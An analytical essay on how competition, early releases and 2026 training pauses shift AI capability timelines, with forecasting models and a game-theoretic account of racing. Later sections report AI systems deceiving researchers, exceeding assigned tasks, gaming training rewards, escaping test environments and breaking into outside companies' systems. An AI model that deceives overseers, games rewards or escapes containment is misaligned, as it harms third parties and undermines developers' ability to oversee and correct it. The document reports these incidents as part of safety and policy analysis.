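Algorithmic efficiency improves an estimated 3.5-fold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for a little more than half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A national project that got two years ahead in training compute alone would then be only about one year ahead in capability. It could gain more than a year if it also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, because better algorithms would arrive sooner.

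For longer periods, the model treats better algorithms as the result of experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too, in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, and that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. This leads to a simple rule:

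**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power**

If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their performance should come mostly from computing power. A single slope fitted both families well across about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call this evidence limited.

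Their rule can also give a rough idea of how much competition might matter. If developers reached a capability after 36 months of steady growth in computing power, and competition was responsible for a tenth of the growth rate, they would have needed 40 months without it, so competition brought the capability forward by four months. The gain would be a year if competition was responsible for a quarter of the growth rate, and three years if it was responsible for half. The size of the effect therefore depends on this share, which nobody has estimated. OpenAI's fairly steady growth since 2018 suggests the share is small, unless its growth would have slowed without rivals.

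The rule may also no longer hold. It assumes that computing power limits research and that AI systems don't speed research up by doing the work of human researchers. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI systems have started to do so, since the pace of progress about doubled without faster growth in training compute. The rule could still hold if Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew much faster than before. Otherwise, it underestimates how quickly capabilities can now advance, and extra spending on chips explains less of the change than it used to.

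### Why early gains may be partly borrowed

A developer that spends more this year reaches the limits on money, chips and electricity sooner. After that, it can grow only as fast as those limits allow, while a slower developer continues to catch up. Slower progress in later years therefore offsets some of the progress that competition brings forward.

Epoch AI estimates how long developers have to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

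| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
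| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They prefer to pay for a smaller increase and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next, so longer waits delay each decision. If OpenAI's computing power had kept growing at its 2025 rate, the company would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

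A limit on the supply of computing power can at first preserve a gain from competition and later erase it. As an invented example, suppose a leading developer's computing power doubles every six months with competition and every eight months without it. In both cases, the most the world can supply starts at 16 times what the developer has today and doubles every year.

| Computing power, compared with today | Reached with competition | Reached without competition | Time gained |
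|---|---|---|---|
| 64 times | 3 years | 4 years | 12 months |
| 256 times | 4 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 months |
| 1,024 times | 6 years | 6 years 8 months | 8 months |
| 4,096 times | 8 years | 8 years | None |

With competition, the developer reaches the limit after four years and then has to slow down. Without competition, it reaches the limit after eight years, and by then it has as much computing power as it would have had with competition. If transformative AI needs 256 times today's computing power, competition makes that much available 16 months sooner. If it needs 4,096 times, competition doesn't change when enough computing power is available, although the earlier experiments may still have led to better algorithms.

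Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in computing power could delay AI capabilities. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing power grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under their rule, AI systems would first complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant capabilities because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

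Reasoning training may similarly have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later. It initially used about 1% as much computing power as pre-training, so developers could increase it very cheaply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase it tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pre-training in eight months. Any further increase would then require a much larger total budget. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

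No such slowdown had appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

Competition can also raise the limits themselves. xAI built a data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can drastically shorten some of the waits in the table. Large orders also give chipmakers a reason to build factories they would otherwise have built later or not at all. If competition led chipmakers to double the limit in the example from the start, the developer would reach 4,096 times today's computing power after seven years instead of eight, and slower progress later would not cancel out that gain.

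## How an early release can feed back into later capabilities

Releasing a finished model early may make later models exist sooner. A popular product brings its developer money, staff and data for the next round of research, and rivals learn from it what is worth building. If these effects are large, a developer that cuts its release lag also brings later capabilities forward.

### What a release brings in

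The most obvious gain from an early release is money. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and analysts at UBS said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Such growth can persuade investors who don't read test scores, and subscriptions help pay for the next model.

Investors don't always need a release, though. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI depended on when OpenAI had a model to show, not on a public launch. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged version of their language model GPT-2. Gates was the only holdout among the Microsoft executives considering the investment, and the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. The journalist Karen Hao tells this story in a book excerpted at length in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted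 as moderate accelerationists*, an essay explicitly labeled "not a balanced analysis". As part of the deal, Microsoft also supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which OpenAI wanted for GPT-3.

Demand for chips affects capabilities more slowly. When a product takes off, developers order more hardware, which gives Nvidia and its suppliers reason to design better chips and expand their factories. But a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so factories that companies ordered because of ChatGPT would start production in late 2026 at the earliest. The supply of researchers also grows slowly because training one takes years. In the short run, a hit product mostly draws people from other fields or from one AI company to another.

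A released model also gives its developer data on what people ask for and where the model fails. OpenAI named "learning from deployment" as one aim of its approach to releasing GPT-4. Developers can use people's ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made GPT-4 a better assistant but hardly changed its exam results. The reasoning training behind much of the progress since 2024 relies on problems with checkable answers, which developers can collect without any users. Usage data therefore probably does more to improve existing products than to make new capabilities arrive sooner.

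Rivals also learn from a release, but their researchers can respond to it sooner than executives and investors do. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020. According to Hao, researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies then wanted to build larger models. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, moved more resources into language models. But Google's leaders rejected a proposal by Jeff Dean, then its head of research, to pool computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders weren't interested either. Both companies changed course only after ChatGPT was released. Chinese investors also held back until they saw evidence that customers would pay.

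ChatGPT convinced the people who controlled budgets that larger models worked, as GPT-3 had already convinced researchers. Some of the technical lessons had spread without a product. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. A developer that holds back a product but publishes its methods may still speed up its rivals.

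### What a release uses up

Answering customers' questions takes computing power that the developer could have used for research. Under Gan's arrival formula, if serving customers reduced the share used for research from 50% to 40%, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 19.3 months.

If a release cuts research's share of computing power from 50% to 40%, research keeps the same amount as before when the product pays for 25% more computing power overall, because 40% of the larger total equals 50% of the original. A product that pays for more than this speeds up research, while one that loses money in a price war slows it down. OpenAI's products seem to have helped its research at first, since most of its computing power in 2024 still went to experiments. In its "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI shifted some computing power back towards ChatGPT.

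An early release also alerts governments sooner. If alarmed voters and officials pass rules that slow development, the release could delay later capabilities. But a release can make such rules harder to pass by giving more large companies a stake in rapid progress. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried about this in early 2023 because Microsoft and Google had just committed themselves to AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that large companies often support regulation that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't.

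### One to sixteen weeks

Habryka was arguing with Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and was defending that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. Christiano later added a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was judging his own work, but he also counted himself among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI.

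Habryka thought the effect was much larger. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more than the training method. A participant in the online discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* offers some support for this, pointing out that OpenAI had released a nearly equivalent model about a week before ChatGPT. He had tested that model on trivia questions and found it only a bit better than its predecessor. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign of what happens without RLHF, since it behaved so erratically in February 2023 that he considered it commercially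 unviable. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on the effect. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

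Habryka counted the $10 billion three to five times more heavily than ordinary AI investment, because much of it would go to companies trying directly to build general intelligence. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Together, these two considerations brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks.

Neither man showed a full calculation, but a simple formula comes close to both results. If investment grows by a factor of G each year, and an event makes it larger by a fraction f from then on, investment reaches any given level earlier by

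**time gained in years = ln(1 + f) / ln(G)**

| Extra investment | Where the figure comes from | Time gained if investment doubles each year | Time gained if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion on $500 billion | 1.5 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| 5% | $10 billion on $200 billion | 3.7 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 6% | $10 billion on $500 billion, counted three times | 4.4 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
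| 25% | $10 billion on $200 billion, counted five times | 16.8 weeks | 10.6 weeks |

The top two rows cover Christiano's range and the bottom two overlap with Habryka's, so most of their disagreement is about how much weight to give the money. The formula favors both estimates because it assumes that the extra investment never fades and that capabilities keep pace with spending.

The base of $200–500 billion is doubtful as well. Another participant calculated that if four large technology companies had each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, each could have paid for about 55,000 AI staff and their equipment, which seemed far too many. He guessed that all the large companies combined had invested $50 billion. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allowed for start-ups gives a base of $150 billion. An extra $10 billion would then increase investment by almost 7%, which is about three weeks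 of growth if investment triples each year.

How long the extra investment lasted matters more than the base. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because most people hadn't realised how good language models had become, and he thought they would have found out when GPT-4 appeared at the latest. GPT-4 came out 104 days (about 15 weeks) after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT only moved some investment forward by up to that long. Habryka's upper estimate, that the whole field gained 16 weeks, is slightly longer than this gap. It could be right only if GPT-4 alone would have had a weaker effect, or if ChatGPT changed the industry permanently.

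Christiano also argued that slowing investment now leads to faster growth later, from a lower starting point. He would rather transformative AI arrive when the training run costs $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers who have spent little so far can scale up very suddenly. If he is right, slower growth later would offset part of any speedup from ChatGPT before transformative AI arrived.

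### Months of product and months of progress

A few months later, there was a similar argument about Anthropic. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) listed building a successful but careful AI company as one way to make AI safer. A commenter named Simeon objected that such a company makes the leader "feel the heat". He roughly estimated that Anthropic's existence had already brought transformative AI forward by three to five months.

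Simeon based his figure mainly on his belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. He argued that Google had not been a serious competitor since ChatGPT's launch, so without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had no close competitor. In his view, OpenAI could then have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and later with a GPT-4 that couldn't yet run programs or connect to outside services, but it had to respond to a version of Claude that could read far longer texts.

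Even if Simeon was right about the launches, they concern when products were released, not when GPT-4 first existed. Karnofsky called it a big leap to go from a product arriving N months early to transformative AI arriving N months early, and thought the history of other technologies showed that the timing of a single product matters little. Simeon replied that N months was only a lower bound. He expected the gain to grow because an early release brings in money, chips and talent sooner, and better AI then speeds up AI research.

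Karnofsky answered by imagining that OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 when it did. Research would have continued, since the companies that mattered most were already active and had enough money to work at close to full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out and could have earned just as much. Image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors independently of ChatGPT.

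Karnofsky described two ways in which investment might respond. It might depend on how long ago the excitement began, because investors and new researchers need time to arrive. Releasing ChatGPT three and a half months earlier would then bring everything after it forward by the same amount. Or investment might depend on how good the best public systems are, in which case ChatGPT made a difference only until GPT-4 appeared. If the extra money made research 20% faster for those three and a half months, the gain would be 0.7 months, or about three weeks. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

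Simeon's claim that the gain must grow does not follow from compounding alone. Suppose capability doubles every six months and a release puts the industry three months ahead. At any later date, its best model is 41% more capable than it would have been, and the absolute difference keeps widening, but the industry is still three months ahead. This remains true if AI speeds up AI research, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, because the industry then reaches every later milestone three months early.

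An early release can bring later capabilities forward by less time when part of progress doesn't depend on releases. Suppose spending on chips triples every year, and chips provide 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, whatever developers do. If a release moves the whole path of spending forward by three months, developers reach each level of computing power only about 2.3 months sooner, because they buy chips earlier, when each dollar buys slightly less computing power.

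For the gain to exceed N months, the release has to raise the growth rate permanently. Simeon suggested one way this could happen, which is that a new competitor shows that competing is possible and so encourages others to invest. ChatGPT's success may also have led chipmakers to improve their chips faster. Karnofsky did not see how such effects could add up to more than three months, since he thought almost all of these events would have happened before transformative AI anyway. Simeon distrusted such arguments because they rely on too much certainty about what others would have done.

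They also disagreed about how much one company matters. Karnofsky thought a leader with many competitors would feel pressure whatever any one of them did. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* takes a position between theirs, that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little" because few other companies are really at the frontier. It adds that even a company that doesn't care about catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a launch, such as bugs and security holes, but may worry less about them when someone else could launch first.

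In mid-2022, Karnofsky shared some of Simeon's worry. He took a more negative view of starting a careful AI company then, because it might set off this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and he thought one more competitor would add much less to it.

### What investors did after 2023

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's computing power grew steadily, which supports Karnofsky's view. OpenAI, the company at the frontier, seems to have already been expanding about as fast as it could, unless its growth would have slowed without the money that ChatGPT attracted.

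Revenue growth also fits the view that investment follows the level of capability. Todd estimates that revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Customers were paying for systems that could do more, and a burst of excitement in early 2023 wouldn't explain growth that sped up two years later.

The companies trailing OpenAI fit Simeon's and Habryka's picture better. After ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built Gemini. Meta and the large Chinese companies made similar changes. By November 2025 Google had caught up enough to prompt OpenAI's "code red". xAI also followed OpenAI, but its Grok 3 did not advance the frontier.

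Christiano's argument depends on GPT-4 having the same effect on these companies as ChatGPT did. GPT-3 is a reason to doubt this. Programmers had been able to use it for more than two years before ChatGPT, and Google's and Meta's leaders still hadn't been persuaded to spend heavily, so a free website that anyone could try may have been essential. But Karnofsky gathered from press reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT early, with features it would otherwise have saved for GPT-4. If so, the free chatbot would have arrived a few months later anyway.

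Habryka's heavier weighting of frontier money looks reasonable in hindsight. Berg and Ho estimate that all the AI training hardware in the United States had cost only about $99 billion by mid-2025. If so, spending on frontier systems in 2023 must have been far below $200 billion, and $10 billion more would have been a large addition. But developers couldn't have spent it quickly, because much of it would have had to wait for new data centres.

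The larger estimates in this debate usually concern something other than a release, such as who built the models and when. For example, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, because no other company was prepared to train such large models on so much text. Under most plausible assumptions, the early release of ChatGPT by itself brought later capabilities forward by between a week and three months. A larger estimate requires assuming that Google, Meta and the others would not have joined the competition even after seeing GPT-4.

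### Holding back to avoid speeding up others

OpenAI gave this problem, which it called "acceleration risk", as one reason for its six months of safety work before releasing GPT-4. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the timing of the launch, the announcement and how it sold access would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce acceleration.

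OpenAI doubted that keeping quiet would help, because it had learned from recent launches, such as ChatGPT's, that a low-key announcement achieves little when anyone can easily try the new ability. It gave no similar reason for rejecting the longer delay, which would have moved GPT-4's release to September 2023.

The forecast can't settle the argument over weeks and months, because the system card gives only the direction of the effect. Acceleration risk also covers falling safety standards and the spread of bad norms, so the forecasters may have expected that a delay would mainly make rivals less careless and have little effect on when anyone built a stronger model.

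In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Claude's release lag was therefore nearly a year, longer than GPT-4's.

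If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun about five months earlier. In that case, Simeon's reasoning implies that Anthropic's restraint delayed transformative AI by at least five months, while Christiano's implies a delay of a few weeks at most. Either way, the restraint could help only until someone else released a similar product, which OpenAI did that November.

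Simeon blamed Anthropic for the timing of ChatGPT's launch, even though Anthropic had no chatbot on the market at the time. If he was right, OpenAI was reacting to a product it expected Anthropic to release, and keeping Claude private did not remove the pressure on OpenAI to launch.

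## When release stops but development continues

Anthropic withheld its first Claude from the public in 2022 while using it for research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back finished models in much the same way, and each also paused some of its training. Holding back a finished model delays its release date. Pausing training can also delay the capability date, but only if it interrupts work that the next capability depends on.

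Most of the training that stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), which developers use for reasoning models. The model practises each task in an environment, such as a copy of a program with a bug to fix and a script that scores the result.

| Developer and start | What stopped | What went on | How it ended | Longest direct delay to a capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Use by staff and selected partners | Public release of Fable 5, from the same class of models, on 9 June | None |
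| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | Other work, with fewer staff | Changes resumed after about a month | About a month |
| OpenAI, July | RL on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | The large run restarted on 28 August | Under two months |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Other training | Most RL had resumed by 31 August | About a month |
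| OpenAI, 3 September | General access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | General release of the rest of Astra, and training of later versions | OpenAI planned wider access for defenders | None |
| OpenAI, about 20 September | RL and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests, and launches of other models | Training resumed on 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reportedly, further training of its base model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | None |
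| OpenAI, by 6 October | Release of the model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | Use of the model for research | Still unreleased on 6 October | None |

### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking capabilities (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Nine weeks later, it released Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). The two new models share an underlying architecture, but Fable 5 has additional safety filters (eWeek, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*). The public got a model of this class 15 weeks after internal use began in February, and by then Anthropic had produced a successor to Mythos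 Preview.

OpenAI's Astra has more than one release date, depending on the capability and the user. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying the model. It launched Astra 27 days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the launch, because OpenAI had never announced a launch date. If Astra was otherwise ready on 7 August, the delay was 27 days.

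GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI reportedly cancelled its release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. It didn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further reinforcement learning. It then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as the cancelled model, customers got that level of capability 17 to 47 days late, depending on the planned October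 date.

GPT-6.1 existed by late September, so cancelling its release didn't change when its abilities first existed. The one exception is the ability to work unsupervised, if that means doing so reliably. An office assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did can't be left alone with a long task, so OpenAI didn't yet have that ability in September, and the work on GPT-6.2 was part of creating it.

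The mathematics model is an odder case because mathematicians could read and use its results without access to the model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the model had written, many with proofs a computer can check. The same model was behind a claim OpenAI had made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

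### Stopping training

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

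Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August. It also describes two earlier interruptions. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were adding environments faster than they could check them.

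OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before 29 September, which puts their release within the pause in training.

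### How much delay the pauses could have caused

The table's upper limits assume that the interrupted work was holding up the next capability and that no other work could replace it. On those assumptions, OpenAI's two periods of paused training would have delayed that capability by less than ten weeks in total. The real delay was probably much shorter, because OpenAI kept running smaller experiments in August, and researchers who can't start a large run can still prepare the next one.

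Anthropic may have recovered some of the time it lost to its April freeze. During the freeze, the company found faults in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, including tasks that didn't work and scoring systems that a model could cheat. Training on a broken task wastes computing power. But Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to help with safeguards. These moves slowed research without stopping it, and the resulting delay could be longer than the freeze itself.

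A permanent safeguard can delay development more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If all of OpenAI's research had that overhead, the same hardware would do a sixth less work. Under Gan's arrival formula, an 18-month takeoff period would then last about 19 months, a delay about twice as long as the two-week pause caused.

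Delaying one developer may delay a capability by less, because a competitor can reach it first. Suppose OpenAI would have reached some capability on 1 December and Anthropic on 8 December. If OpenAI alone pauses for three weeks, the capability arrives only one week late, when Anthropic reaches it. In August 2026 both companies had some training on hold, so neither could fully offset the other's delay, though a third developer close behind them could have.

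### Holding back while rivals carry on

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can hold back despite competition. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which gave them an extra reason to show investors rapid progress.

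These pauses were a fairly easy test, though, because they were short and each company decided for itself when to start again. Neither company is known to have stopped for six months while a rival overtook it.

The pauses also had commercial advantages. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have deceived its users, which would have made it a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also had cheaper models to sell. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that by the 6.2 generation, Sol came within half a point of Astra on a test of real programming work, at about a fifth of the cost. When the gap is that small, a company loses little by holding back only its best model.

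Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. By her definition, an 11-day pause could be long enough and a two-month pause too short.

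Rivals learned about some of this restraint only after it had ended. Anthropic first disclosed its pause on 31 August, although the pause was probably in force on the day the company said it didn't need to pause its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, a competitor relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI's training was still paused. A company can't reward a rival for slowing down, or respond when it speeds up again, unless it knows about the change.

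### When two firms would choose to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for pacing prompted the question. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing factors such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g of less than 1.

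A disaster is possible only while the leader is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the existing system remains dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns

**e^(αA₁ − βA₂)**

The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

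When two firms race instead of keeping to the safe speed, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk of disaster is lower than this, racing is worthwhile even when both do it, and they can't keep to the safe speed permanently. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Only a risk above this higher figure makes it worthwhile to slow down, at least briefly, against such a rival. Because the risk can change over time, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant risk that would make racing equally harmful.

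In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 lies between them. Two level firms each get a payoff of 0.400 if both keep to the safe speed and 0.345 if both race, so slowing down together raises the payoff by 16%. But if a firm slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the firm gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than if both race. Both firms prefer that they both keep to the safe speed, but they can still end up racing because each expects the other to race.

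In the model, therefore, rivalry makes restraint impossible only when the danger to the firms is low. Restraint is also easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or the firms are more patient. If firms wait until capability is far enough ahead of safety, even those that would otherwise cooperate keep racing, because the pause would be long and they would face the danger for much of it anyway.

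Restraint also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The leader accepts this because it expects the rival to slow down once they are level. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, the company might pause only if it had a significant lead.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys the result. Both firms have been developing at the safe speed, and each will race forever if it discovers that the other has exceeded it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead after its rival starts racing.

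Their formula gives the following payoffs for the example above, if the risk is 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Keeping to the safe speed has a payoff of 0.400 in every row.

| Lag before the rival sees progress | Payoff from racing in secret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

If the lag is longer than about 0.61, a firm gains more by cheating than by keeping to the safe speed, so the arrangement collapses. The units of time are arbitrary, but a lag of 0.61 is long enough for the cheating firm to raise its profit about 84% above what it would have earned by keeping pace. At a lower risk of 0.6, the longest workable lag falls to about 0.09. Above a risk of 1, cheating isn't worthwhile however long the lag is. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, so the model can't show whether a lag of three months is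 too long.

The 2026 cases show that a developer can disclose a system without releasing it, whereas the model treats hiding a system and not releasing it as the same thing. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, so its rivals knew roughly what the system could do nine weeks before the public got a comparable one. A developer that says what it has built can therefore hold back a dangerous product without making its rivals more suspicious.

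Fudenberg and Koh suggest a stronger version of this, in which an outside evaluator such as METR works inside the company and reports on unreleased systems. That would shorten or remove the lag without a release. It would make mutual restraint possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because with any lag, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race.

### Harm before release

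Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, shares Lawrence Chan's worry about harm before release and puts it more strongly. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He expects a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face incident supports his view, since the models did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Longer testing before release wouldn't have prevented it, and might have given the models more opportunities to do damage.

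An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one because testers often switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI said later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards when they gained access to outside systems.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training can create the problem. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

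Hobbhahn's claim is too broad for harm that people do with a model. A criminal can't use Astra's hacking abilities without access to them, so restricting access helps even while OpenAI trains a stronger version. But attackers could steal a model and use it before its release, and by April Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Unless the model is stolen, the release date matters most for misuse, but the danger of accidents caused by the model itself can begin before the developer has finished building it.

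Fudenberg and Koh leave this out when they calculate what a firm gains by racing in secret, because they assume that hidden systems create no danger until their developer deploys them. Suppose instead that the danger begins as soon as a system exists, and that keeping to the safe speed means holding unreleased systems to the safe level too. A firm that races in secret then faces the danger throughout the lag, before it has earned anything extra. With a lag of 0.5, its payoff falls from 0.395 to 0.252, far below the 0.400 it would get by keeping to the safe speed. In this example, a longer lag makes racing in secret less attractive.

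This deters a developer only if an accident inside the company would cost it as much as the model's disaster, which ends all profits. The July incident did most of its direct damage to other companies, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run less than two months later.

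## What the difference does to forecasts

A pause in training and a postponed launch should change a forecast in different ways. The right change also depends on the event being forecast, and the best-known forecasts of advanced AI are about different events.

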